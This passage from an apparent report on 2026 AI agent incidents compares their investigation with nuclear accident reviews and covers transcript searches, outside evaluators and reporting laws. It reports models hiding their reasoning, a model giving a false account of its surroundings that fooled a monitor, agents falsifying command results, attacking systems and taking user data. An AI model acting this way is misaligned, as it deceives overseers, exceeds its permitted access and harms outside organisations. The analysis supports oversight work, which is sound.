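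The nuclear reviewers could also check people's accounts against physical evidence, such as the doses that revealed the second burst at Wood River Junction. AI investigators rely heavily on transcripts, which include the model's account of its reasoning. Anthropic's earlier research found that advanced models often hide their true reasoning, according to The Record. Network records from outside the sandbox are a better check than the transcripts.

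### Searching the transcripts

Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the group that contained the fourth incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff came across that group in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Preparing for the outside investigation therefore helped find the incident before the investigation began.

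The wider search of about 481 million transcripts began with a scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, which flagged 9.2 million, or about 2 percent. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents. One person spending five minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed nearly 400 years of full-time work, so some automation was unavoidable.

The result is reassuring, but four known incidents are a small test of the search. A method that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time. Another weakness is that the reviewer was a Claude model, and a monitor built on Claude had accepted Mythos 5's false account of its surroundings. A stronger test would hide a few hundred realistic examples among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

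AISI is also auditing its past evaluations. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders, and promised a fuller account.

### Outside investigators

METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader than the one under which Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI. Anthropic is giving METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and is letting employees share confidential information. The initial term is eight weeks, and the two organizations can extend it. As of early December, METR did not appear to have published its findings, so the September explanation still rests on Anthropic's own experiments.

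Nobody outside OpenAI has published a comparable study of the company's decisions. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticized OpenAI's technical report for not reflecting on decision-making and safety culture. OpenAI says it is reviewing its response separately. The gap matters because people above the operators shared responsibility for all 22 process accidents, and an investigation of the agents alone cannot explain why staff let a run continue.

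The terms of outside review have improved since then. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it did not redact anything.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement that gives six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Abdullahi (2026) also reported the arrangement in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* states that the company cannot veto the staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations can publish independently within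 an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Embedded assessors can watch ordinary work before anything goes wrong, which no regulator did at Wood River Junction. But METR now has a role at both companies and is due to review AISI's incident. If it overlooks a type of problem, it may miss it in all three places. OpenAI uses several organizations, which reduces that risk if more than one examines the same tests.

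### Legal duties to report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

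The definition is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and none of the 2026 accounts reports either. Deceiving the developer to get around controls can also count, but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents falsified some command results and attacked the company's own systems, so the deception provision might apply to them. It probably would not apply to a model that mistakes a real company for a practice target.

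The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for its signatories, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It is less clear how these duties apply to a model that a company never puts on the European market, such as the one that drove the Hugging Face intrusion. Both laws place the duty on the developer, so an outside tester could discover an incident without having to report it under either one.

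Data protection law may apply sooner. The Record notes that British and European rules would typically require an organization to notify regulators of a breach like the one in which Opus 4.7 took user data. The organization normally has 72 hours to do so after it learns of the breach. Anthropic contacted the organizations affected by its first three incidents three days after identifying them. It had not managed to reach one of those organizations when it published its account on 30 July.

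US fuel plants must report an accidental criticality to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour. They must also report some losses of safety controls even if no accident follows. A similar duty for AI would have covered the administrator access that OpenAI found on 5 July, before agents harmed Hugging Face.

Such a duty would work only if staff felt able to report problems. Anthropic describes its review as blameless, but a company that publishes a break-in may still expose itself to lawsuits or prosecution. Regulators could reduce this risk by accepting confidential reports of near misses and publishing the lessons without naming the company.
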